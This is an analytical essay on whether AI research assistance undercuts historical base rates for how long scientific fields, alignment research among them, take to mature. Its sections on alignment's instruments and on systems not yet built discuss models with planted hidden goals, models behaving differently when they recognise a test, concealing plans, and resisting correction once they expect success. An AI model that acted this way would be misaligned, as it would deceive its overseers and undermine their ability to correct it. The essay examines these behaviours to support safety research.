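# Whether AI research assistance invalidates historical base rates for how long scientific fields take to mature

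## The historical base rate and the objection from AI research assistance

AI alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is young, and its funders and the people who depend on it want to know how long it will take to develop dependable methods. One way to estimate this is to start from a base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. New sciences have usually taken decades to arrive at shared concepts, reliable methods and settled standards of evidence, so the starting estimate for alignment is also decades. The objection is that AI systems now do a good deal of research work, and because no past field had that help, past timetables may be a poor guide.

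### How a field matures

A field matures when it moves from rival frameworks to shared concepts, methods and standards of evidence. The best-known description of this process is in Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to Kuhn, a mature science goes through stable periods of "normal science", which he likened to solving puzzles. The point of the comparison, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, is that puzzle-solvers have a reasonable chance of success and already know roughly what kind of puzzle they face and which methods might solve it. Solutions accumulate because researchers don't have to reargue the foundations. They share theories, values, instruments, techniques and even some metaphysics, which Kuhn collectively called the disciplinary matrix.

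An immature science has no such body of commitments. Competing schools use different procedures and theories and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals, which slows progress even within each school. The period ends when one school solves some of their shared problems so impressively that members of the other schools join it. Their shared admiration turns the solution into what Kuhn called an exemplar, which serves as a source of new puzzles, a model for attacking them, and a standard for judging proposed answers. Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry is one of Kuhn's cases.

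Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic in this sense. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what an agent is), defines the term in *Pre-paradigmatic* as lacking any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Under this definition, researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that a paradigm would have to deal with. Many of Dovetail's projects are therefore attempts to find definitions.

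If that diagnosis is right, adding researchers helps less than one might hope, because they join one school or another and the field still needs a solution that all the schools accept. Kuhn's mechanism does not specify how long reaching one takes. Agreement would not show that anyone had solved alignment either, since Kuhn measured progress by puzzles solved and denied that this brought a theory nearer to the truth. Alignment researchers could all settle on an exemplar that works for today's systems and fails on stronger ones.

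### Calendar years and person-years

To estimate the wait, a forecaster needs past cases and a unit of measurement. The unit can be the calendar year or the person-year, which is one person's full-time work for a year and measures labour regardless of how long the effort lasted. One explicit attempt to use both is *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a post from early 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. The post starts from a diagram by Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, which ranks how hard alignment might be on a scale running from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. The author then asked how much work each of these had taken.

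| Effort | Calendar span | Person-years | Average full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | about 1700 to 1900 (200 years) | 15,000–30,000 | 75–150 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903 to 1972 (69 years) | 3.3–3.7 million | 48,000–54,000 |
| P versus NP (unsolved) | 55 years so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55–110 |
| AI safety and alignment (unfinished) | 25 years so far | 3,600–27,000 | 140–1,100 |

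The last column is simple division. The other figures are rough, and language models made most of them. The author used Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to estimate steam engines, rocketry and P versus NP, and collected several estimates for alignment from versions of Claude and ChatGPT. All are Fermi estimates, which multiply a few guessed quantities to get the order of magnitude. The largest item in the steam engine estimate is boiler inspectors, at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, but the note beside it gives 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The difference may be because there were few inspectors for most of the period. For alignment, the models used the same headcount, from a 2025 survey of the field by Stephen McAleese, but their ranges still differed widely. ChatGPT alone produced both 3,500 to 7,900 and 12,000 to 26,000. The author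 found no clear reason for the spread, so he kept the lowest minimum and the highest maximum and added a little for relevant work in learning theory.

The counting rules also differ. The steam-engine figure covers only people who worked mainly on safety, while the rocketry figure covers all the engineering, because the author saw no clean way to separate the safety work.

The main conclusion, that the time a field takes is not proportional to its labour, would hold even if these estimates were off by a factor of two or three. By 1945 rocketry had used up 42 of its 69 years but an estimated less than 0.2 per cent of its labour. About 97 per cent of the work took place between 1958 and 1972. Labour on steam-engine safety was also uneven, with about two thirds going into boiler inspection after 1855. Developing the science of thermodynamics, the part of the story closest to what Kuhn described,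 took about 60 years but only 500 to 1,200 person-years, or about 4 per cent of the total.

P versus NP is the extreme case. In the 55 years since Stephen Cook framed the problem, mathematicians have spent about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it, roughly the labour that NASA's programmes of 1958 to 1972 used in an average week. A government could not have solved the problem by hiring on that scale for a week, because the work is so abstract that, as the LessWrong author notes, very few people are qualified or motivated to do it. A problem that takes few person-years can therefore still take a very long time, and a forecaster who saw only the person-year total would badly misjudge the date.

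Converting labour back into a date requires a further assumption about how fast the field grows. The author guesses that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done, and takes from McAleese a growth rate of roughly 20 per cent a year. Suppose that alignment is a tenth done and that cumulative work also keeps growing by 20 per cent a year. The work is complete when the total has grown tenfold, which takes ln 10 / ln 1.2 years, or about 12.6. If the amount of work done each year immediately began growing by 50 per cent a year instead, finishing would take about 7.5 years. The same person-year estimate therefore gives dates about five years apart. Both calculations also assume that labour is what limits the field. If the field needs a new idea instead, headcount is little help in predicting when that idea will come.

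### The objection

The LessWrong author thought that work on P versus NP would be rather difficult to scale up without AI at or above human level. He mentioned two promising lines of attack, one of which was to show that the permanent of a matrix is much harder to compute than its determinant, although the two formulas differ only in the signs of their terms. Within the year, AI systems had produced proofs on that point. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that complexity theorists had regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, and that neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley built to attack this question. Some of the human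 person-years in the count were therefore apparently spent on work that did not lead to the proofs.

P versus NP is still open. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported on 28 November that the recent results had set off feverish speculation about which problem would be solved next. Those results include a Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859. A few days earlier, Aaronson (2026), a specialist who has written a survey of P versus NP, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

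The objection generalises from cases like this one. The time a past field took was roughly the work it needed divided by the rate at which trained people could do that work. AI systems raise the rate, and a company can run thousands of copies at once, so a shortage of qualified people need not hold a field back as it held back P versus NP. If that shortage accounted for most of the decades in the record, those decades do not predict how long a field without the shortage will take. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* makes a similar argument: a data centre full of sufficiently aligned, near-genius AI systems might do millions of person-years of alignment work within a few years, roughly as much work as the Apollo programme took. However, the paper would leave planning, supervision, checking and independent replication to humans, and safety work needs an unusual amount of all of these.

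Mathematics is also close to the best case for the objection. Mathematicians need no telescopes or laboratories, and a program called Lean can check mechanically whether each step of a formal proof follows from the last. But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's own documentation as saying that no human mathematician had checked the proof of Valiant's conjecture. Lean confirms the statements in the formal files, but someone still has to judge whether those statements capture everything the paper claims. Aaronson assumes such proofs are correct unless he learns otherwise, but expects that understanding them might take years. Those years belong in the estimate because a field's maturity depends on what its community of researchers shares.

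### What "invalidates" could mean

Someone who says that AI assistance invalidates the historical record may mean that the record now carries no information. That would be true if AI had changed every stage of research that used to take time, each by an amount nobody can estimate. But then there would be no historical reason to expect alignment to take decades or to expect it to be quick, and the range of possible dates would widen in both directions.

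A more modest claim is that the record needs rescaling. On this view, past fields still show how much work a new science takes, and the forecaster divides that work by a speedup, the time a piece of work took before divided by the time it takes with AI assistance. The record needed some such correction even before AI, because an engineer in 1870 had no computer and slow post, and a person-year of that engineer's work is hardly the same unit as one in 2026. But the speedup shortens the wait by less than its size suggests, because most of a growing field's labour falls in its late years. The field that is a tenth done and growing by 20 per cent a year would finish in 12.6 years without AI assistance. If AI doubled every researcher's output from today, it would finish in about 9.4 years, not the 6.3 that halving would give. A tenfold speedup would bring that down to about 3.5 years. These figures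 apply one speedup to all the work, and the gain is smaller if some stages speed up less than others.

One can also accept every striking result from AI and hold that historical base rates still apply, if the slow parts of past fields were slow for reasons that better or faster reasoning does not affect. For example, a material that fails after ten years of service takes ten years to show it, however capable the researchers are. A field dominated by such waits would need far fewer person-years with AI assistance but would mature at about the same date. The rocketry figures do not rule this out for rocketry, since they show when people did the work but not what the early pioneers were waiting for.

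Totals like those in the table cannot settle which of these views is right, because each total combines different kinds of stages, and we need to know which ones set the pace. Researchers had to build instruments and get access to what they studied. Chemists, for example, needed the balance. Researchers also had to run experiments, such as the steam engineers' tests of boiler materials. They had to develop concepts such as energy and entropy, and they had to agree on theories and on rules like the boiler codes, which turned findings into common practice. AI assistance may shorten some of these stages a great deal and others hardly at all. The historical record is a poor guide only to the extent that AI shortens the stages that took most of the time.

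AI research assistance also speeds up capabilities research, the work on making AI systems able to do more, or the same at lower cost. Even if alignment matured in a quarter of the usual time, it could still mature after the systems it was meant for have been built.

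## Building instruments and getting access to the thing studied

Some fields stalled because nobody could make the observation that would have settled an argument. Aristarchus of Samos suggested in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Copernicus worked the idea out in detail in 1543. Most astronomers rejected it, with good reason. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over a year, but nobody could see this shift, called parallax. Either the Earth stood still or the stars were enormously far away, and astronomers could not work out which by reasoning alone.

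Telescopes gave astronomers evidence in about two years that they had lacked for eighteen centuries. The instruments appeared in the Netherlands in 1608. In January 1610 Galileo used one to find moons circling Jupiter, which showed that at least some bodies do not circle the Earth. Later that year he watched Venus go through a full set of phases, as the Moon does, which would be impossible if Venus always stayed between the Earth and the Sun, as the Ptolemaic system required.

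Astronomers still had no proof that the Earth moves. Tycho Brahe's compromise system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a motionless Earth, fitted Jupiter's moons and Venus's phases equally well. Nobody measured a stellar parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position caused by the Earth's orbit, until 1838, when Friedrich Bessel found one of about a third of an arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Tycho's naked-eye measurements were good to about 60 arcseconds, so Bessel needed an instrument nearly 200 times more precise.

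In 1609 Johannes Kepler published his finding that Mars moves in an ellipse, which he had worked out from Tycho Brahe's naked-eye records through years of hand calculation. An AI system with the same records could presumably have reached that result much sooner, but it could not have found Jupiter's moons in them, because seeing the moons required a telescope.

### From the first diffraction pattern to the first protein

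X-ray crystallography is a modern case with a better-documented wait. In 1912 Max von Laue passed X-rays through a crystal and recorded a pattern of spots on a photographic plate. The pattern depends on how the atoms are arranged, and within about a year William and Lawrence Bragg used such patterns to work out the structures of simple crystals like table salt. The first protein structure came in 1958, when John Kendrew's group in Cambridge published a rough structure of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle.

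Several different problems filled those 46 years. Protein crystals gave useless pictures until 1934, when J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot found that the crystals had to stay wet. Even then, a photograph recorded only the strength of each scattered ray. Calculating the positions of the atoms also requires each ray's phase, meaning how its peaks line up with those of the other rays. In 1953 Max Perutz found a way to infer the phases for proteins by attaching heavy atoms to haemoglobin and seeing how the spots in the photographs changed. Kendrew's group then needed about five more years of crystal preparation, measurement and calculation.

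AI assistance would have cut the calculation to almost nothing. It might also have led to Perutz's heavy-atom step sooner. Crystallographers had been using heavy atoms on small molecules since the 1930s, but they doubted that the effect would show up in a molecule with thousands of atoms. An assistant that knew the earlier work could have checked this with arithmetic. But somebody would still have had to grow the crystals, keep them wet and photograph them.

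AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, depended on decades of experiments, although its speed may make it look like a counterexample. It can predict in minutes what took Kendrew's group years, and Pushmeet Kohli, who works at Google DeepMind, describes AI as science's newest instrument and AlphaFold as the solution to a grand challenge. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had already determined, most of them by crystallography, and it arrived six decades after the first one.

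### How often a new tool comes first

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought this pattern was general. In *Interview with Warren Wiscombe on scientific programing* (2013), Wiscombe, an atmospheric scientist, recalls Dyson's view that science is always short of good tools but never of new ideas. According to *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*, published by Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Dyson thought the best account of tool-driven science was the philosopher Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997), which the article contrasts with Kuhn's concept-driven history. If Dyson was right, the objection from AI assistance loses some force, because ideas are the easiest thing for AI systems to supply.

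*Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) records the methods used in the main publications behind 761 major discoveries. The sample consists of all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022 and 228 others from seven textbooks about great scientists. Every Nobel discovery depended on what Krauss calls a sophisticated method or instrument, but this category includes mathematics and statistics, so the Nash equilibrium, a result in game theory, counts alongside work done with lasers and centrifuges. The breakdown by method is more informative, with 94 per cent of the 761 discoveries requiring observation, 75 per cent requiring experiments, and only 6 per cent using neither.

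Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, classed 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or 28 per cent, as methods or tools in their own right. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald (2012), in *There is Nothing so Theoretical as a Good Method*, found a much larger share when he sorted the science prizes of 1991 to 2011 into theory and method, putting 63 of 77 under method. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, because Greenwald's method category includes findings such as the detection of the neutrino. He judged that 71 per cent of the awards he classed as method went to people who had created the method themselves.

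For a forecaster, how soon discoveries follow new tools matters more than what share of discoveries depend on them. Ekers (2010), in *Big and Small*, cites Martin Harwit's finding that the most important astronomical discoveries usually come within five years of the technology that makes them possible. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) finds a similar pattern for apparently lucky discoveries. About one in six of the more than 750 major discoveries in its sample involved a reported moment of chance, and these tended to follow shortly after a new tool. AcademicJobs' *Nature study tools drive science discoveries and predict breakthroughs*, a secondhand summary of Krauss's research, reports that the average gap between tool and discovery was 30 years in the 1800s, and that 51 per cent of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool.

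This evidence suggests that much of the waiting took place before the tool existed, but it is too weak to show how much. Prize committees and textbook writers chose these discoveries because they succeeded, so the samples leave out good instruments that led nowhere and questions that stayed open for decades after the instrument was ready. Protein structure would have looked like one of those open questions in 1950.

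### Which steps AI shortens

An instrument maker has to design the device, build it, calibrate it against something already understood, and learn when to believe its readings. The historical cases suggest that AI could save the most time on design. Krauss examined the ten tools that led to the most later Nobel discoveries. Six of them cost under $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices, and the average number of inventors was 1.2. Ernest Lawrence's first particle accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, or $467 today. A lack of money or labour can hardly have delayed these tools. Someone had to run into the limits of an existing tool and think of a better one. Eight of the ten inventors had trained in more than one field, which suggests that knowledge of what other fields could offer was scarce. AI systems trained on the literature of every field are well placed to help supply that knowledge. The title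 of Evans's *Nature* review of Krauss's *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026) draws the same lesson, calling AI systems most useful as designers of new tools.

Building is slower to change, and in many fields it now matters more than it did in Lawrence's day. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026) describes how research instruments have moved from the table top to very large shared facilities since the middle of the twentieth century. Ekers traces the same path in astronomy, from instruments that one researcher could afford to ones that no single nation can. LIGO, which first detected gravitational waves in 2015, must measure changes in distance of about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Its earlier version ran from 2002 to 2010 without detecting any gravitational waves, and LIGO succeeded only after it was rebuilt to be more sensitive. Better design software might have brought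 the second version sooner, but engineers would still have had to make and install the mirrors.

Researchers need access to the thing they study to calibrate their instruments and trust the results. Ekers notes that instrument errors are the most common cause of unusual results in astronomy, so an observer who doesn't understand the instrument can't tell a discovery from a fault. LIGO's designers dealt with this partly by building two detectors thousands of kilometres apart, because a passing lorry would disturb only one of them. AI can search records for faults faster than people can, and in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) accepts that capable agents should reduce the effort validation takes. But he cautions that some checks need information that reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made.

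### Alignment's instruments

Alignment researchers' instruments are mostly software. Researchers use interpretability tools to examine the activity inside a model and try to identify what it represents. They use evaluations to give a model set tasks and record what it does. They also deliberately train some models to misbehave, such as by pursuing a hidden goal, to have a known case to study. Building any of these involves writing code and running models, which AI agents do well. For alignment, AI shortens both design and construction, so the decades that other sciences spent waiting for hardware are a poor guide to how long this stage will take.

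A field can move quickly when the things it studies exist inside a computer. DeBardeleben describes a table that lists the largest known network for each of 126 combinations of two limits: how many links each point may have, and how many steps may separate any two points. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors replaced 192 records across 80 of the 126 combinations. DeBardeleben cautions that the historical log is incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the surge. If AI did cause it, it helped that a computer can confirm with certainty that a proposed network meets the limits.

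Alignment has no such test. If an interpretability tool finds no hidden goal in a model, the model may have none or the tool may have missed it. Researchers therefore calibrate their tools on deliberately misaligned models. One team plants a flaw, and another tries to find it with the tool. AI agents can produce such models in large numbers, which makes this kind of calibration much faster. But it doesn't show whether planted flaws resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training, so a tool that catches every planted flaw might still miss those.

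The thing measured can also react to the measurement. Galileo's observations didn't change how Jupiter's moons moved, but a language model receives the test as input and may behave differently when that input looks like a test. Running more evaluations of the same kind doesn't remove this problem. Researchers need an independent way to tell whether a model has recognised the test, and they would have to calibrate that method as well.

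### Systems that do not exist yet

Lack of access limits alignment research more fundamentally than lack of instruments. The field's hardest problem concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, which nobody has built. Jupiter existed before astronomers had telescopes to study it, but alignment researchers could have excellent instruments and still have no ASI to study until capabilities researchers build one.

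Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that building ASI with present methods would kill everyone. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws on the history of astronomy. Scholars had converged on an Earth-centred system by 500 CE and held to it until Galileo's telescope observations forced them to change. Yudkowsky and Soares think science usually works this way: a community settles on a wrong theory and corrects it when the evidence forces it to. With ASI, they argue, the error would become clear only when the system destroyed humanity, leaving no one to propose a better theory. They think humanity could probably solve the alignment problem in a hundred years with unlimited retries. But they expect that even three hundred years of work would very likely end in the wrong answer if researchers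 couldn't watch AI become radically smarter a few times.

This argument weakens both the objection from AI assistance and the historical base rate. If AI made researchers think a hundred times faster, they could do three hundred years of theory in three, but on this view the theory would still probably be wrong. The base rate would also be too optimistic, because it comes from fields that took decades to mature even though people could learn from repeated failures. Engineers, for example, could examine a burst boiler and change the next one.

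The history of astronomy supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less neatly than they suggest. Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons did not settle the question, and Kepler had made progress without a telescope. More importantly, astronomers could watch Jupiter and its moons from a safe distance and learn from that small system about the larger one they could not step outside. Data like Krauss's also gives some reason to doubt that science habitually settles on errors. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* reports that scientists have abandoned only 1 per cent of over 750 major discoveries. That figure is weak evidence, because lists of great discoveries omit most theories that turned out to be wrong, and the surviving ones had been through the corrections that Yudkowsky and Soares say would be missing.

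A better reply is that weaker systems supply relevant evidence. Researchers can study how training produces unintended goals in models too limited to do much damage, where a theory can fail without catastrophe and then be revised. They can also test extrapolation by using what they learned from one generation of models to make a written prediction about the next, then checking it when the new model arrives. On this view, faster capabilities research helps alignment by providing better models to study sooner. Researchers can't learn how a model conceals a plan lasting several weeks by studying one that loses track of its task after ten minutes, and a theorist in 1990 had almost nothing to examine, despite having decades to work.

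The disagreement is then about how far such evidence applies to more capable models. Suppose a model would resist correction only if it expected to succeed. Until it is capable enough to expect that, it will behave like a model that would never resist, so even a long run of successful predictions cannot distinguish the two. If nothing else important changes as models pass that point, the earlier evidence still applies and the earlier attempts count as real retries, but if resistance first becomes worthwhile there, those attempts tested something else. Yudkowsky and Soares give no calculation behind "very likely", so the strength of their conclusion depends on a judgement about this one transition.

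Interpretability could narrow the gap, because researchers might be able to detect a disposition to resist inside a model before the model could act on it. They would need tools they had good reason to trust on flaws that nobody planted. AI assistance can speed up building those tools, and researchers can do much of the preparation in advance. But they can't do the final calibration until each new model exists, and they have to finish it before the developers build a successor, for which the results may no longer hold.

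## Running experiments faster

Once researchers have instruments and something to study, their pace depends on how quickly they can get through experiments. For each experiment, they decide what to try, prepare and run it, wait for the result, and work out what it means. AI systems can directly speed up the reasoning involved in deciding and interpreting. Handling samples, which includes preparing, moving and measuring them, requires hands or robots. Researchers also have to wait while cells grow or a patient recovers, and much of that wait is incompressible time, the part of a process that more or better reasoning cannot shorten.

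### One cycle, step by step

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks recently automated most of the experimental cycle in a search for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes each round. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells, with 78 recipes to a plate and four copies of each, and a program rejected any design the robots could not carry out. Robots then dispensed the liquids, and the mixtures stood for about 20 hours while the protein formed. The test protein glows, so an instrument measured the yield from each well's brightness. GPT-5 then analysed the readings and designed the next round.

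Six rounds took six months. If each round's plates were incubated in parallel, the reactions took 120 hours, or five days, and GPT-5's reasoning is very unlikely to account for the rest. People did a lot of work in between. Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded the reagents, and after the first plates they reformulated several stock solutions because identical wells were giving very different yields. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, switched to a different DNA template, improved the way they prepared the cell extract, and retested the best recipes by hand in tubes. Some incubations also ran past 20 hours when the laboratory was busy.

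The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent below the previous record of $698. That record is a weak baseline because Smith and colleagues calculated it from another group's published figures and did not run the old recipe beside the new one. GPT-5 got that group's paper, internet access and data-analysis tools in the fourth round, when the staff's better DNA template and cell extract also came into use, so the jump in performance that followed has several possible causes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the new record took two months and three rounds from that point, and acknowledges that the result covers one protein in one system. Nobody gave a human team the same robots for the same six months, so the project shows that the cycle can run this way but not how much faster it runs than with a human team.

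### Estimates for biomedical research

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the speedup for a whole discipline. They divided a project into nine tasks: synthesising existing knowledge, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, carrying out the experiments, analysing data, interpreting results, writing the manuscript, and getting it published. They classed only carrying out the experiments as physical, and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

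They then searched the literature for measured or claimed speedups and found 20 in 16 publications. These fell into two groups, one below 3x and the other above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive ones. From the lower group they took 2x as what AI at the time could deliver on either kind of task. From the upper group they took 25x for physical tasks and 100x for cognitive tasks as what highly autonomous future systems might reach. Their search ended in March 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the 2x figure is out of date.

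The evidence for a 100x speedup is thin. One estimate comes from PaperQA2, an AI system that wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes each. The human baseline of 10 to 40 hours comes from a 2008 feature in Wikipedia's newsletter about people who write its most polished articles. Another estimate comes from an agent that finished a standard gene-expression analysis in five minutes, compared with the 10 to 12 hours that two bioinformatics facilities give for such a job. Both estimates compare a machine's running time with a person's working time and leave out the time someone needs to check the result.

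Hebenstreit and colleagues also recognised that some time would not shrink. In their example, a 36-month project includes three months of biological waiting. With the largest speedups on everything else, the project takes 3.6 months, three of them spent waiting.

Eight researchers who had led or coordinated biomedical studies in leading journals were asked to judge these estimates against a project of their own, assuming that everyone involved, including ethics committees and journal editors, had very capable AI. Those projects had taken 72 months on average, including about 20 months carrying out experiments. All seven who answered thought 100x was too high for designing experiments. Seven of the eight thought it was too high for generating hypotheses, and seven thought 25x was too high for carrying out experiments. They were more receptive to the estimates for paperwork. Four of seven found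 100x plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight for writing manuscripts.

The researchers also rated twelve possible limits on acceleration. Counting the ratings they gave puts these six highest:

| Limit | Rated major or crucial | Rated crucial |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific community's ability to absorb new tools | 6 of 8 | 2 |
| Human ethical judgement | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Biological and physical time | 4 of 8 | 3 |
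| Input data | 4 of 8 | 3 |
| Human accountability | 4 of 8 | 3 |
| Adaptation of institutions | 4 of 8 | 2 |

Eight people are too few for a precise ranking, but the first limit is the only one that nobody rated below moderate. Ratings of biological time ranged from crucial to insignificant, probably because the projects differed. One researcher had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had been looking for effects three months after a treatment.

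Hebenstreit and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that cognitive tasks filled 73 per cent of these projects, since AI can speed those up most. But their cognitive category includes publication, which took nearly 14 months on average, and ethics approval, which took about two. Little of that time is spent thinking, since one study they cite found that peer review took 17 weeks and another found that reviewers spend about six hours on each review. Without publication and ethics approval, the cognitive share drops to about half. The rest of the time goes on laboratory work and waiting for other people, who have to change their own procedures before AI can help.

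### Measured speedups and their baselines

Laboratory robots have produced some of the largest reported speedups, but the size of the speedup depends heavily on what the robot is compared with. In one case that Hebenstreit and colleagues include, a mobile robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. One person spending half a day on each experiment would have needed 344 days, so the robot was about 43 times faster. But the half-day figure is an estimate that assumes a chemist works on one sample at a time, while the robot handled 16 in parallel. Compared with semi-automated equipment, the robot was estimated to be only about 10 times faster.

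Another robotic system made 20 nerve-targeting compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours for the same 20 by hand, a 1.7x speedup.

A third case is a laboratory that engineers proteins automatically. The project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with an estimated six to twelve months by hand, so the actual speedup was between none and 2x. The developers thought better planning could have cut the project to two months, and that continuous operation could have cut it to one or two weeks, a speedup of 15x to 50x. Hebenstreit and colleagues included all three figures among their 20 values. Eight of their values for physical tasks are above 10x. Four of those eight are this hypothetical best case, a projection, a doctoral student's anecdote and a claim by Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that rents out robotic laboratories. Emerald claims 90x for producing data but only 2x for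 the time it takes a customer to publish.

In a self-driving laboratory, robots run experiments and software chooses each one based on earlier results, so that better choices reduce the number needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this reduction with an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the software needs. Across the studies reviewed, the factor ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. It counts experiments rather than hours, and the usual reference method was random sampling, which few chemists use to choose experiments.

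Comparisons with people were rare and showed smaller advantages for the software. In a search for the best temperature for making a material, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10. In a harder problem with ten variables, 50 expert chemists got better yields than the software over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the software had overtaken them, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

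Adesiji and colleagues also found that the software's lead over random sampling peaked after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable. It then shrank, because with enough trials random sampling also gets close to the best result. A laboratory whose robots can run thousands of experiments therefore gains less from using software to choose them, so multiplying the gain from robots by the gain from software would overstate the total.

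Reports from 2026 describe faster and larger laboratories. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a group that tested 30 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide in two hours. By comparison, *Infrastructure First* (2026) puts conventional work at a few experiments per person per day, and rarely more than about ten reactions a day in organic synthesis. Carnegie Mellon University has put more than 80 major instruments into a shared 60,000-square-foot robotic laboratory.

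Automation does speed up experiments, but a two-hour test can't show whether a catalyst still works after a year. Automation also makes some mistakes more harmful. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command to a laboratory can break equipment or endanger people, whereas a false sentence from a language model is a nuisance.

### Cheap screening and expensive drugs

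Drug development has already gone through something like the change people expect from AI. Over several decades, machines made some of its most laborious steps far cheaper. Robots began testing huge collections of compounds, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by several orders of magnitude. If experiments had been holding the field back, new drugs should have become cheaper to develop.

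*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 paper in which Scannell and colleagues found that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug had roughly doubled every nine years. At that rate, the cost rises about a hundredfold in 60 years. The trend is called Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), with "Moore" spelled backwards.

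Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give two main reasons. Clinical trials have become more expensive as companies spend more on recruiting patients, monitoring and administration. New drugs also have to improve on a growing stock of existing ones, which makes a benefit harder to demonstrate. Faster screening doesn't lower these trial costs or make a benefit easier to demonstrate.

The third reason is that a cheap screening test usually measures whether a compound acts on an isolated protein or on cells in a dish, not whether it helps a patient. Suppose that test scores and effectiveness in patients both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. If a company tests 100 compounds and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The compound's expected effectiveness in patients is the correlation times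 the score, or about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

If robots test 10,000 compounds instead of 100, the top score rises only to about 3.9, because each further step up the bell curve takes many more candidates. With the same correlation of 0.5, the expected quality rises to about 1.9. But if the cheaper test has a correlation of 0.3, the expected quality is about 1.2, slightly worse than before. The break-even correlation is about 0.33, so in this example a fall from 0.5 to 0.33 in how well the test predicts the outcome cancels the hundredfold increase in testing.

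The same arithmetic also supports the case for AI. Raising the correlation from 0.33 to 0.5 would help as much as a hundredfold increase in screening, and AI systems might do that by better predicting which compounds will work in people. Screening robots could not improve those predictions, so Eroom's law is weak evidence against a technology that improves judgement as well as throughput. But such predictions require data from patients, which trials produce slowly, and the published literature tends to leave out the failures.

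The best-known AI success so far does not settle whether historical base rates still hold. One company reported going from discovery to a candidate drug for pulmonary fibrosis in 18 months, against the usual five or six years, and Hebenstreit and colleagues suggest that such speedups could help break Eroom's law. That comparison uses a general industry figure, not a similar project. The saving also comes before clinical trials, and Tomašev and colleagues write that the whole process of testing a new molecule can take a decade.

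Eroom's law also measures dollars per drug, not how fast a science matures. Biologists learned a great deal from cheap sequencing even as drugs became more expensive to develop. The lesson for forecasters is that making a step a thousand times cheaper speeds up a field only if that step was holding it back, and researchers may respond by doing more of whatever has become cheap. One of the eight biomedical researchers recalled a project that spent 12 months of laboratory work optimising the wrong thing, and worried that a robotic laboratory could waste money faster.

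### Cycles that fit inside a computer

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, grades disciplines on a scale from research that people do alone to research that AI does alone. Computer science and mathematics rank highest, because programs and proofs are already digital and a machine can run or check them within minutes. Physics, chemistry, materials science and parts of biology come next, where simulators or robots can automate part of the research cycle. Medicine, the social sciences and the earth sciences rank lower, because researchers there depend on patients, on evidence that takes a long time to gather, or on systems they cannot manipulate. Even the highest-ranked fields have only reached the stage where AI does substantial work and people verify it.

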